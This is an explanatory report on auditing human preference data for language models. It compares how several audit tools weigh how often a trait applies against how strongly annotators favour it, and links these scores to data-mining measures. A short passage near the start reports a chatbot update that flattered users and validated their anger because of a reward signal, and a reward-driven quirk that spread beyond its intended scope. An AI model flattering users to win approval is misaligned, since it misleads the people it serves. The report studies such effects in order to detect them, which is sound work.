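# Weighing How Often a Trait Applies Against How Strongly People Prefer It in Audits of Preference Data

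## What does an audit of preference data measure?

Preference data are records of people choosing between AI-written answers. Usually, a person gives a prompt, such as a question or a request, to two language models, reads both responses and marks the better one. Each record is called a comparison, the person who marks it is an annotator, and a collection of comparisons is a preference dataset. People audit a preference dataset to find out which traits of the responses, such as length, layout, politeness or refusal to answer, are associated with being preferred.

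Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, divide the making of a preference dataset into three steps. Someone writes a prompt, models produce candidate responses, and an annotator labels the winner. The second step limits what an audit can find, because an audit can only find preferences about traits on which the two responses differ. If both responses in every comparison express secular values, the dataset holds no information about whether annotators prefer secular or traditional ones, however many annotators took part.

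### What the data are for

Developers use preference data mainly to train reward models, which score responses. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so comparisons are a practical way to collect judgements about tone, safety or helpfulness. To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model, remove its final layer and add one that outputs a single number, the reward. The standard way to connect rewards to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

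P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices annotators made. Developers then train the chatbot itself to produce responses with high rewards. This procedure doesn't use annotators' reasons for their choices, so any trait that separates winning responses from losing ones can raise the reward, whether or not the developer wanted it to.

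The other main use is ranking chatbots. On the public website Chatbot Arena, later LMArena, visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models, vote, and only then see the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, scoring each model rather than each response. By 2024 they had over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models. The scores determine the leaderboard, so a trait that wins votes can also raise a model's rank. Arena, the site's operator, says that academic researchers, AI companies and news outlets cite its leaderboards.

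Two episodes at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggest why a developer would want to examine its feedback. In April 2025 the company released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among the likely causes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's pre-release tests had produced good results, but none tracked sycophancy.

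The later episode involved a much rarer habit, mentioning goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI's models did more and more often starting with GPT-5.1. Staff compared outputs containing those words with outputs for the same task that lacked them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit still spread to responses without the personality.

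Neither case is strictly an audit of pairwise human choices, but the same hazard exists there. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena's users tend to vote against responses that refuse a request, often in favour of toxic ones. A developer would presumably want to know this before training on the votes.

### One comparison, step by step

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a preference dataset that concentrates on controversial and value-laden topics. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The comparison consists only of the prompt, the two responses and this choice.

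To learn about traits from preference data, an auditor also needs a trait vote for each trait, which is a judgement of which of the two responses shows that trait more. The judge can be a person but is usually another language model. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025), an open-source toolkit for these audits, uses Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge and supplies a list of 40 traits. The judge reads both responses and answers "A", "B", "Both" or "None" for each trait, without being told which response the annotator chose.

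Suppose the judge compares the two answers about South Africa. For the trait "is more verbose", it should pick GPT-4's answer, which the annotator also picked, so the comparison is a win for verbosity. For "is more concise", it should pick the two-word answer, which the annotator rejected, so the comparison is a loss for conciseness. For "is more offensive", neither answer qualifies, so the judge votes "None" and the trait is not applicable.

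The Feedback Forensics annotations treat a trait as "not applicable" when it does not apply to either response, and also when both responses show it equally. In both cases, the trait counts as a vote for neither response. An auditor therefore learns nothing about how people feel about refusals from two equally blunt refusals of the same request. A trait counts only when it separates the two responses, so it can be common in a dataset's text but seldom count.

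Annotators can also decline to choose. The votes that LMArena (2025) published have four possible results: the first model, the second model, a tie, or both bad. Findeis and colleagues leave ties out when they calculate agreement.

### Coverage, agreement, strength and base rate

With a trait vote for every comparison, an auditor can count wins (W) and losses (L) among all N comparisons. Three quantities follow.

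- **Coverage** is the share of comparisons in which the trait separates the two responses: r = (W + L) / N. Findeis and colleagues use the name "relevance" for it, and Movva and colleagues report a similar figure as "prevalence".
- **Agreement** is the share of those comparisons in which the annotator preferred the response that shows the trait more: a = W / (W + L).
- **Strength** is agreement on a scale with zero in the middle: s = 2a − 1, which equals (W − L) / (W + L). It runs from −1, where the response with more of the trait always loses, to 1, where it always wins.

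The level of agreement at which strength is zero depends on a fourth quantity, the **base rate**, which is how often the outcome occurs regardless of the trait. In most data the base rate has to be measured. If 90% of a shop's customers buy bread, and 90% of those who buy butter also buy bread, then buying butter has no association with buying bread. In pairwise preference data the base rate is one half by construction, since every decided comparison has one winner and one loser. A trait with an agreement of 0.5 therefore has no association with winning, and its strength is zero.

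Strength in this sense is a special case of Cohen's kappa, a common measure of how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. Kappa is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. When c is 0.5, this reduces to 2a − 1. The Feedback Forensics web app therefore lists this quantity as "kappa" and uses "strength" for kappa multiplied by coverage.

To check the judge's trait votes, two of the toolkit's developers labelled 101 Arena comparisons by hand for ten traits without seeing those votes. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, voted once per comparison. On average, it matched their pooled labels 80% of the time on whether a trait applied and 88% of the time on which response showed it more. The two developers agreed with each other at about the same rates, 82% and 88%. After a correction for chance, however, their average agreement (kappa) was only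 0.34 on whether a trait applied, against 0.60 on which response showed it more. Coverage, or how often a trait applies, therefore seems to be the less reliable measurement. People can usually tell which answer is more polite, but are less sure whether politeness is relevant at all. The judge agreed with the humans on which response showed a trait more every time for refusals, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness.

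### Five traits from Chatbot Arena

Findeis and colleagues applied their toolkit to 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Feedback Forensics describes these as a subsample of 100,000 publicly released comparisons, all in English and from June to August 2024. Five of the 40 traits show the range of results an audit can produce.

| The response that… | Coverage (r) | Agreement (a) | Strength (s) |
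|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.62 | +0.24 |
| is more verbose | 0.96 | 0.58 | +0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.30 | 0.675 | +0.35 |
| refuses to answer | 0.07 | 0.125 | −0.75 |
| is more offensive | 0.007 | 0.87 | +0.74 |

We can turn two of these rows back into counts if we assume the annotator picked a winner in each comparison. The responses differed in offensiveness in 70 of the 10,000 comparisons. Offensiveness has a strength of +0.74, which means an agreement of 0.87, so the more offensive response won about 61 times and lost about 9. The responses differed in formatting in 7,082 comparisons. Formatting has a strength of +0.24, which means an agreement of 0.62, or about 4,390 wins and 2,690 losses.

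These figures describe one dataset and do not carry over to people in general. They depend on both the prompts and the models that answered them. Offensiveness has a strength of −0.70 in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with votes from four people on each, and −0.43 in PRISM. Refusals go from −0.75 on Arena to +0.18 in MultiPref. Coverage also varies. The two responses differ in formatting in 71% of pairs on Arena, 47% in MultiPref and 20% in PRISM, where the conversations are mostly about values and give models less reason to use headings and lists.

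### Which trait explains the preferences?

All the quantities above are correlations, so a trait can explain what Arena's visitors chose only in a weak sense. None of them shows why an annotator preferred one response to another. GPT-4's answer about South Africa was longer than its rival, more accurate and more careful about its own limits. The annotator may have cared only about accuracy, but the audit would still count a win for verbosity. Such overlap is common on Arena, where the response the judge picks as more factually correct also tends to be longer and more structured. The prompt can also make a correlation misleading. Someone who asks for an insulting limerick may pick the ruder of two attempts because it did the job better, without liking rudeness in general.

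When Findeis and colleagues call a trait "encouraged", they mean only that preferences correlate with it, and they note that annotators may not have intended to encourage it. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can still learn a feature even if it doesn't cause human choices, because the model trains on the same correlations that the auditor measures.

Even in the weak sense the question is ambiguous, because it runs together two different things that someone might want to know.

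An audit can measure how much of the dataset a trait accounts for. An auditor who knew only which response had more structured formatting, and always guessed that it won, would be right in about 4,390 of the 7,082 comparisons where formatting differs. Coin tosses would be right in 3,541, so knowing the formatting adds about 850 correct guesses. The same exercise with offensiveness gives 61 correct guesses where coin tosses would give 35, a gain of 26 in a dataset of 10,000. By this measure, formatting explains a fair amount of the dataset and offensiveness almost nothing.

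An audit can also measure how much a trait matters when it is present. Based on the Arena figures, an annotator has an 87% chance of choosing the more offensive of two responses, but a 62% chance of choosing the one with more structured formatting, which is not very far from a coin toss. By this measure, offensiveness explains much more of the annotator's choice than formatting does.

The conflict also appears between less extreme traits. Verbosity would give the guessing auditor more extra correct guesses than factual correctness (about 770 against 525), although factual correctness has over twice the strength. Sorting the five traits by coverage gives almost exactly the reverse of sorting them by the size of their strength. This is partly an effect of which traits are in the table, since a rare trait can also be weak. Emojis, for example, separate only 2% of the Arena pairs and have a strength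 of +0.08. But for traits like these five, an auditor who wants a single ranking has to decide how much coverage should count.

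## How do current tools combine coverage and strength?

The scoring formulas in current audit tools determine how much coverage counts. The formulas are easier to compare in a common form, r^ω × s, where r is coverage, s is strength and ω (omega) is the **coverage exponent**. With ω = 0, coverage has no effect on the score, and with ω = 1, it counts in full.

To find the exponent ω in any formula, one can halve the number of comparisons in which a trait applies, without changing how often annotators favour the trait when it applies. ω is 1 if the score falls by half, 0 if it stays the same, and one half if it falls by about 29%, because the square root of one half is about 0.71.

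### Feedback Forensics

Findeis and colleagues gathered the toolkit's 40 traits from research papers, online discussions of chatbot personalities, and the output of two automatic tools. They sorted the traits into five groups: format, tone, engagement and sycophancy, safety and harm, and reasoning. Users can also supply their own list. For each trait, the toolkit computes Cohen's kappa between the judge's votes and the annotators' choices.

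Software usually estimates the chance agreement in kappa from the data. If two labellers both pick the second response most of the time, they will often match by chance, so the estimate rises. Findeis and colleagues instead fix chance agreement at one half, because their judge sees the responses in random order and so can't share the annotators' preference for one position. The choice matters for MultiPref, where 77% of the recorded preferences are for the second response. Chance agreement estimated from that dataset ranges from 0.32 to 0.72, depending on the trait, and using the estimate changes the score for "is more concise" from −0.29 to −0.06.

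The toolkit multiplies this version of kappa, which equals s, by coverage, and the number of applicable comparisons cancels out:

r × s = (W + L)/N × (W − L)/(W + L) = (W − L)/N

If every comparison has a winner, the score is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons. On Arena, this is about (4,390 − 2,690)/10,000, or 0.17, for formatting and (61 − 9)/10,000, or 0.005, for offensiveness. The score is also twice the share of extra correct guesses someone could make by knowing the trait, which is about 850 in 10,000 for formatting. Halving the coverage halves the score, so ω is 1.

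Findeis and colleagues call this product "strength", which can easily mislead, so this report uses the term "coverage-weighted strength" instead. For example, refusals on Arena have a "strength" of −0.05 in the toolkit's tables but a strength of −0.75 as defined here.

The toolkit has no minimum coverage. It greys out traits whose agreement could easily be due to chance, after correcting for testing many traits at once, but a trait with 61 wins out of 70 easily passes such a test. A rare trait therefore stays in the results, usually with a score close to zero, which makes it look much like a common trait that has no effect. For example, the Arena scores for "is more offensive" and "is more polite" both round to 0.01, although offensiveness has a strength of 0.74 at 0.7% coverage and politeness has a strength of 0.01 at 42% coverage. The Feedback Forensics web app reports coverage, agreement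 and kappa alongside the product, so users can tell the two cases apart from those columns.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, the constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process, starting from annotators' choices and looking for a short list of principles that a language model could use to reproduce them. Feedback Forensics, a later project by several of the same people, reuses much of this five-step pipeline.

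1. A language model reads one comparison at a time, including the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". By default it receives two different prompts per comparison, to draw out a wide range of principles.
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar wording.
3. The program picks one principle at random from each group and drops the rest as duplicates.
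4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison and votes for the first response, the second response or "not relevant". The program counts how many votes match the annotators' choices and how many contradict them.
5. The program filters the principles, sorts them and returns the top few as the constitution.

The last step uses coverage twice. The program first discards every principle that is relevant to less than a set share of the data, 10% by default. Findeis and colleagues introduced this cut-off to avoid overly specific principles that do not generalise. The program then sorts the remaining principles by correct votes minus incorrect votes, W − L. This equals N × r × s, so the order is the same as the Feedback Forensics score would give on the same votes, and ω is again 1.

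The cut-off does not depend on strength. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, it removes a principle that applies to 900 and is right every time, but keeps one that applies to 1,000 and is right 51% of the time. Under W − L, the removed principle would score 900 and the kept one 20. On Arena, a score of 900 would rank sixth among the encouraged traits on the Feedback Forensics list, just ahead of bold and italic text.

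The Arena figures for those 40 traits give a rough idea of what an auditor could lose by dropping traits with coverage below 10%. Fourteen traits fall below that cutoff, including the three with the greatest strength in either direction (refusals, offensiveness and inappropriate language) and five of the six in the "safety and harm" group. The only trait left in that group would be "includes more ethical considerations", which has 19% coverage and almost zero strength. The loss also depends on the dataset. In PRISM, refusals separate 16% of the pairs, so the same cutoff would keep them.

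The program also keeps only principles that help to reproduce the choices, in effect those with more correct than incorrect votes, so it drops principles that favour traits people dislike. A principle in favour of refusing would fail on Arena even if it applied to half the data. The dislike of refusals can appear in the constitution only if the language model happens to propose a principle in favour of answers that don't refuse.

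In the Feedback Forensics paper, Findeis and colleagues ran the method on 1,000 MultiPref comparisons and tested 400 principles for each set of annotators. Only three principles passed the cut-off for the experts and five for the non-experts. Most of the proposals fitted only the comparison that had prompted them, which is a fair reason to have a cut-off. The principles that passed were broad, such as "provides more detailed explanations".

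The method's developers skipped the final filter when looking for biases. They generated and tested 400 principles on 1,000 comparisons, picked out suspicious ones by hand, including some with limited coverage, and tested these again on about 13,000 comparisons. They then reported coverage and agreement separately. One such principle is to prefer responses that emphasise neutrality over providing information. It agreed with annotators 58% of the time on PRISM, where it applied to 46% of comparisons, and 41% of the time on Arena, where it applied to 10%. On AlpacaEval, it applied to only about 14 of 648 comparisons (2%), too few to conclude anything. The standard filter would have kept this principle only for PRISM, which would have hidden the contrast with Arena.

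### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) mainly examines how two particular models differ. It defines a "vibe" as an axis along which two texts can differ perceptibly, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads a small sample of prompts with both models' responses, five at a time, and proposes axes. Two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then each judge every pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. If a judge's answer changes with the order, its vote becomes 0. The program averages the two judges' votes and rounds the result to 1 (the first model is higher on the axis), −1 (lower) or 0 (similar, or not applicable). It rounds halves away from zero, so a trait counts as applying even if only one judge detects a difference.

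The main score, called separability, is the average of these votes over all comparisons. The average includes the zeros, so a trait that applies half as often gets half the score, which means ω is 1. Separability is a coverage-weighted strength, but its outcome is which model wrote the response rather than which response won, so it doesn't involve preferences. Feedback Forensics can make the same calculation when a user wants to describe a model rather than a set of annotators.

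VibeCheck drops a vibe if the two judges agree poorly (a kappa below 0.2) or if its separability is below 0.05. The separability cutoff presumably applies in either direction, since the published results include negative scores. Separability can never exceed coverage, so this cutoff removes every trait with coverage under 5%. Slightly more common traits pass only if the same model shows more of the trait in a large majority of the cases where the two models differ. For example, if two models' responses differed in refusing on 7% of prompts, as Arena's do, refusals would pass only if the same model did the refusing in at least 86% of those cases. If the two models refused equally often but on different prompts, separability would be zero, and VibeCheck would drop the trait even if users hated every refusal. This is a serious drawback for auditing preferences. VibeCheck has no matching threshold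 for preference, because Dunlap and colleagues assume that the axes GPT-4o proposes already matter to users.

VibeCheck then brings in preferences through a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the first response wins from a weighted sum of its votes on all the surviving vibes. Each vibe's weight, called its coefficient, indicates how much that vibe matters. Findeis and colleagues describe these coefficients as standardised within each run, which gives coverage a partial weight, for reasons explained with the next tool. They also describe a separate preference score in VibeCheck, which they consider equivalent to their own r × s.

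Tools that use the same formula can still produce different scores. Findeis and colleagues had VibeCheck score ten of their traits on 1,000 MultiPref comparisons, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both tools. VibeCheck's preference scores had the same sign as the Feedback Forensics scores for eight of the ten traits. But VibeCheck scored verbosity at about zero and conciseness at 0.01, while Feedback Forensics scored them at 0.23 and −0.25. If the formulas are equivalent, the differences must come from the votes, which depend on how each tool words a trait and treats inconsistent answers.

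Dunlap and colleagues' results also suggest that telling models apart is a different task from explaining preferences. They compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Arena data. The vibes they found were 80% accurate at identifying which model wrote a response, but only 61% accurate at predicting which response users preferred.

### What's In My Human Feedback?

WIMHF, a method named after the title of Movva and colleagues' paper, finds traits without prompting a language model to propose them. It turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only four on average are active in any one pair. A positive value means the first response shows the feature more, a negative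 value means the second does, and zero means the feature is absent.

To find out what a numerical feature represents, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and have it describe how the responses differ. A smaller model then judges 300 other pairs by that description. They keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. On Arena, 22 of the 32 features passed.

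Finally, they fit a logistic regression for each feature, with the difference in word count as a second predictor to separate the feature's effect from that of length. They publish two figures per feature. The **win-rate change** is the difference between a response's predicted chance of winning when it shows more of the feature and when it shows less, at equal length. Apart from the control for length, this is the same as strength, so ω is 0. **Prevalence**, the share of pairs in which the feature is active, has its own column, so readers can see how often a feature applies separately from how much it matters. On Arena, refusing the user's request has a win-rate change of −31% at 16% prevalence, and Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text has +19% at 45%.

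This prevalence differs slightly from coverage based on a judge's votes. Because four of 32 features are active per pair, the average prevalence is about 12.5% in any dataset. Smaller differences count as absent, which may be why Markdown formatting has a prevalence of 45% here, while Feedback Forensics finds a formatting difference in 71% of Arena pairs.

The figures for refusals differ in the other direction, with −0.75 at 7% coverage in Feedback Forensics and −0.31 at 16% in WIMHF. Yet multiplying coverage by strength gives −0.05 in both cases. This can happen when one tool defines a trait more broadly and the trait makes no difference in the additional comparisons. Those comparisons add as many wins as losses, so strength falls but W − L stays the same. The match may be partly luck, since Movva and colleagues used a different selection of Arena data, without prompts that have objectively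 correct answers. For formatting, the two products differ, at 0.17 and 0.09.

### How standardising brings coverage back in

Movva and colleagues rank features by importance using the size of their regression coefficients (β), rather than the win-rate change. They first standardise each feature by dividing its values by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Analysts often do this to put predictors on a common scale, but here it also gives weight to coverage.

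To see why, take a feature that can only be 1, −1 or 0. Movva and colleagues swap the two responses at random, so 1 and −1 are equally common and the average is zero. The variance is then the average of the squared values. Each active pair contributes 1 and each inactive pair 0, so the variance equals the coverage, r, and the standard deviation is √r. Let b be the coefficient before standardising. Dividing the feature by √r has to multiply its coefficient by √r, or the predictions would change:

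β = b × √r

For a single trait with no length control, b is the log-odds of winning, ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is agreement. This is close to 2s unless the strength, s, is very large. The standardised coefficient is therefore about 2s√r, and ω is about one half.

WIMHF's features take many values besides 1, −1 and 0, so the formula is only approximate for them. The formula can be checked against the results for Community Alignment, a dataset of value-laden conversations in which a single model wrote several deliberately different responses to each prompt. Movva and colleagues published coefficients, averaged over individual annotators, for some of the dataset's features. The fourth column below is calculated from only the coverage and the win-rate change.

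| Feature | Coverage | Win-rate change | Expected β (b × √r) | Published β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, practical suggestions | 24% | +36% | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Prose instead of lists | 16% | −48% | −0.42 | −0.37 |
| Environmental sustainability | 13% | −34% | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | 27% | −25% | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | 10% | −35% | −0.23 | −0.25 |

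The fit is close. Without the factor of √r, the expected values would be roughly two to three times too large. The exponent also affects the order of the coefficients. Prose without an outline or template has the third-largest win-rate change of the five but the smallest coefficient, because it has the lowest coverage. Cultural or spiritual reflections have the smallest win-rate change, but their higher coverage gives them a larger coefficient than that prose.

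The same thing happens to the two Arena features. Refusals rank well above Markdown formatting by win-rate change but well below it by r × s. With an exponent of one half they tie, each having an expected coefficient of about 0.26. An auditor who reads that WIMHF ranks features by their effect on preference may not realise that coverage also influences the ranking.

### WIMHF against Inverse Constitutional AI

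Movva and colleagues compared their method, WIMHF, with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, using each method's top ten features on each dataset. For each method and dataset, they entered all ten features into one regression that controlled for length, and counted how many were still statistically significant predictors of preferences. The total was 43 of 50 for WIMHF and 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both methods' features into the same regression, the totals were 34 and 21. WIMHF did not lead on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each method had eight significant features on its own, but Inverse Constitutional AI kept all eight in the joint regression and WIMHF kept only four.

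This is not evidence that an exponent of one half works better than an exponent of one, because the methods also differ in how they find traits, and the test suits WIMHF's ranking particularly well. For features with modest effects, the margin of error of a standardised coefficient is about the same whatever the coverage, so the features with the largest coefficients are roughly the ones most likely to be significant. The test and WIMHF's feature selection also both control for length, while Inverse Constitutional AI can fill several of its ten places with principles that mostly reward longer answers.

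Movva and colleagues also found that none of the top principles from Inverse Constitutional AI captured Arena users' preference for unsafe responses or for Markdown formatting. They don't attribute this to the 10% cut-off. The cut-off can't explain the formatting result, because formatting is far too common. It could explain the result for unsafe responses, because refusals are above the cut-off by WIMHF's figure (16%) but below it by Feedback Forensics' figure (7%). Movva and colleagues conclude that the two methods can complement each other, since WIMHF tends to find specific patterns and Inverse Constitutional AI broader ones.

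### Coverage before the scoring starts

A trait also has to get onto the list before any formula can score it, and automatic discovery tends to favour common traits. VibeCheck begins with a sample of 20 prompts. A trait that separates 7% of pairs has a 77% chance of showing up in at least one of them, while a trait at 0.7%, like offensiveness on Arena, has a 13% chance. When VibeCheck summarises the proposals, it keeps the axes that come up most often, which further disadvantages rare traits.

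Inverse Constitutional AI proposes principles from individual comparisons, so a single comparison can introduce a rare trait. The method then groups the principles and randomly keeps one from each group, which may drop that trait. The developers warn that with too few groups, good principles may never be tested.

The number of features limits which traits WIMHF can find. Its autoencoder learns to reconstruct the differences between responses as accurately as possible, so it is unlikely to use one of its 32 features for a difference that hardly ever occurs. Movva and colleagues also tried using more features. On Community Alignment, 128 features yielded 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 from the standard 32, although a larger share were redundant or hard to interpret. Using more features did not improve the prediction of preferences on average, but rare traits have little effect on that average,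 so it can't show whether an auditor would have wanted to know about them.

A hand-written list like the one in Feedback Forensics avoids this problem because a person can add a trait even if it applies to only one comparison in a thousand, but they have to think of the trait first.

### The tools side by side

VibeCheck and WIMHF each appear more than once in the table, because they produce several scores with different exponents.

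| Tool and score | Formula | Coverage exponent (ω) | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Forensics, "strength" | r × s = (W − L)/N | 1 | None on coverage; greys out results that are not significant |
| Inverse Constitutional AI, order of principles | W − L | 1 | Coverage below 10% (default); principles that don't help to reproduce the choices |
| VibeCheck, separability | Average vote over all comparisons, with the model as the outcome | 1 | Separability below 0.05; kappa between judges below 0.2 |
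| VibeCheck, preference score | Equivalent to r × s | 1 | Same as for separability |
| VibeCheck, preference coefficient | Standardised coefficient, all vibes together | About ½ | Same as for separability |
| WIMHF, ranking of features | Size of standardised β, controlling for length | About ½ | Features whose description fails the accuracy check |
| WIMHF, win-rate change | About s, controlling for length | 0 | Same check; a chart comparing datasets also omits features below 5% prevalence |

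## Which data-mining measures apply, and which give the same ranking?

The audit tools use coverage exponents of 0, about one half, or 1. The same three values appear in data mining, where researchers have ranked patterns in shop receipts since the early 1990s. They have proposed dozens of ranking formulas, called interestingness measures, and an auditor could in principle apply any of them to preference data. But most of the well-known ones would rank a dataset's traits in one of only three orders.

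### Rules from shopping baskets

Rakesh Agrawal, Tomasz Imieliński and Arun Swami introduced association rules in 1993. A rule has the form "if X, then Y", for example "if a receipt includes butter, it also includes bread". Suppose a shop has 1,000 receipts, of which 200 include butter, 600 include bread and 150 include both. **Support** is the share of all receipts that include both items, here 15%. **Confidence** is the share of butter receipts that also include bread, here 150 of 200, or 75%. In the original method, the user set a minimum for each measure and kept every rule that met both.

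This tends to leave far too many rules. Kirchgessner, Leroy and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Interestingness Measures in Practice*, searched 290 million receipts from the French supermarket chain Intermarché for rules that link a group of customers to a type of product. They found 2,746,418 rules that occurred at least 1,000 times, and 15,063 of these had a confidence of at least 50%. Sorting by confidence did not help much, because the top ten rules all linked customers over 65 in some part of France to dairy products, which are popular anyway.

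A rule can have high confidence just because its outcome is common. Hahsler and Hornik (2018) showed this in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, using simulated receipts on which every item appeared independently of the others. Confidence still rose with the popularity of the item on the right-hand side of the rule. Many of the later measures therefore compare a rule with the base rate, P(Y), which is 60% for bread.

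### The main measures

In the formulas below, P(X) is the share of baskets that contain X, and P(XY) is the share that contain both X and Y. Each definition ends with the value for butter and bread.

- **Lift** is confidence divided by the base rate, or P(XY) / (P(X)P(Y)). It equals 1 when the items are unrelated. Sergey Brin and colleagues used it in 1997 under the name "interest". (0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25)
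- **Added value** is confidence minus the base rate. (0.15)
- **Conviction**, also from Brin and colleagues, is the number of exceptions to the rule that chance would produce, divided by the actual number. Chance would put 80 butter baskets without bread in this shop, and there are 50. (1.6)
- **Odds** are the cases where the rule holds divided by the exceptions, 150 to 50. The **odds ratio** divides these odds by the odds of bread in baskets without butter, 450 to 350. (3 and 2.33)
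- **Leverage** is P(XY) − P(X)P(Y), the share of baskets that contain both items beyond what chance would produce. Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro proposed it in 1991. (0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03, or 30 baskets)
- **Weighted relative accuracy** is added value multiplied by P(X). Nada Lavrač, Peter Flach and Blaž Zupan introduced it in 1999. It is algebraically the same as leverage. (0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03)
- **Correlation** is leverage divided by the standard deviations of X and Y, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. (0.15)
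- **Chi-square** adds up the squared gaps between the actual counts and those expected by chance, each divided by the expected count. For a table like this one, it equals the number of baskets times the squared correlation, so it grows with the amount of data. (23.4)
- The **J-measure**, from work by Padhraic Smyth and Rodney Goodman in the early 1990s, is P(X) times the information, in bits, that X provides about Y. (0.014 bits)

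The measures' names are less reliable than their formulas, partly because the same measure can have several names. Guillaume, Grissa and Mephu Nguifo (2012), in *Categorization of interestingness measures for knowledge extraction*, collected 69 measures and had 61 left after removing duplicates. Added value, for example, is also called "centred confidence" and "Pavillon". It is more dangerous when different formulas share a name. Kannan and Bhaskaran (2009), in *Association Rule Pruning based on Interestingness Measures with Clustering*, list two formulas called leverage, the one above and another that subtracts P(X)P(Y) from confidence instead of from support.

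The two leverage formulas can give very different results. Kannan and Bhaskaran took 2,332 rules from a survey of distance-learning students and picked out 44 that represented the rest. They then repeated the selection using only the 500 rules that scored highest on each measure. They recovered 37 of the 44 with Piatetsky-Shapiro's leverage, but only 3 with the other formula. An auditor should check which formula a software package uses for "leverage". "Prevalence" also needs checking, because it means the base rate, P(Y), in Kannan and Bhaskaran's list but coverage in WIMHF.

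### Requirements and property tables

Researchers tried to reduce the large number of candidate measures by specifying how a good one should behave. Piatetsky-Shapiro set three requirements in 1991, which *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues, 2013) summarises roughly as follows.

1. The score is zero, or another constant known in advance, when X and Y are unrelated.
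2. The score rises if X and Y occur together more often while each remains equally common overall.
3. The score falls if X or Y becomes more common while the two occur together no more often than before.

Confidence fails the first requirement in shopping data because, for an unrelated pair, it equals the base rate, which would be 60% for bread and perhaps 1% for saffron. Lift and leverage meet all three requirements.

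Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2004) argue in *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis* that the right measure depends on the application, and they describe properties to check before choosing one. In an earlier version of this work, they compared 21 measures on Piatetsky-Shapiro's requirements and five further properties. Liqiang Geng and Howard Hamilton used the resulting table in their influential 2006 survey of the field, and Shaikh and colleagues reproduce its entries for four measures. Three of the four are not on the list above: cosine, which is P(XY) / √(P(X)P(Y)); Yule's Q, which is the odds ratio converted to a scale from −1 to 1; and the Gini index, which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y.

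| Property | Lift | Cosine | Yule's Q | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant when X and Y are unrelated | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rises with joint occurrences | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Falls if X or Y alone becomes more common | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same for "if X, then Y" and "if Y, then X" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes only its sign if X becomes "not X" | No | No | Yes | No |
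| Unchanged if both X and Y are negated | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unchanged if a row or column of the table is multiplied by a constant | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unchanged by extra baskets with neither X nor Y | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the four has every property. Guillaume and colleagues extended the comparison to 61 measures and 19 properties and sorted the measures into seven classes. Such tables help rule out measures with an unwanted property, but they are a poor way to predict which measures will rank rules alike. Kirchgessner and colleagues found no connection between Geng and Hamilton's properties and the groups of measures that gave similar rankings on supermarket data. Shaikh and colleagues also note that closely correlated measures often have different properties. Working out what each formula becomes on preference data is more useful for an auditor who mainly wants to know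 whether two formulas would produce different lists of traits.

### From baskets to comparisons

Preference data can be treated as shopping data, with each response as a basket and each comparison as a pair of baskets. One of the two baskets contains the item "preferred". If the trait applies, one of the two also contains "shows the trait more". The rule to score is "if a response shows the trait more than its rival, it is preferred".

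In the Arena sample, 10,000 comparisons make 20,000 baskets. Assuming that every comparison has a winner, 10,000 baskets contain "preferred", 7,082 contain "more structured formatting", and about 4,390 contain both. In general,

P(X) = r/2,  P(Y) = 1/2,  P(XY) = r × a/2

where r is coverage and a is agreement. Confidence is P(XY) / P(X), which is simply a.

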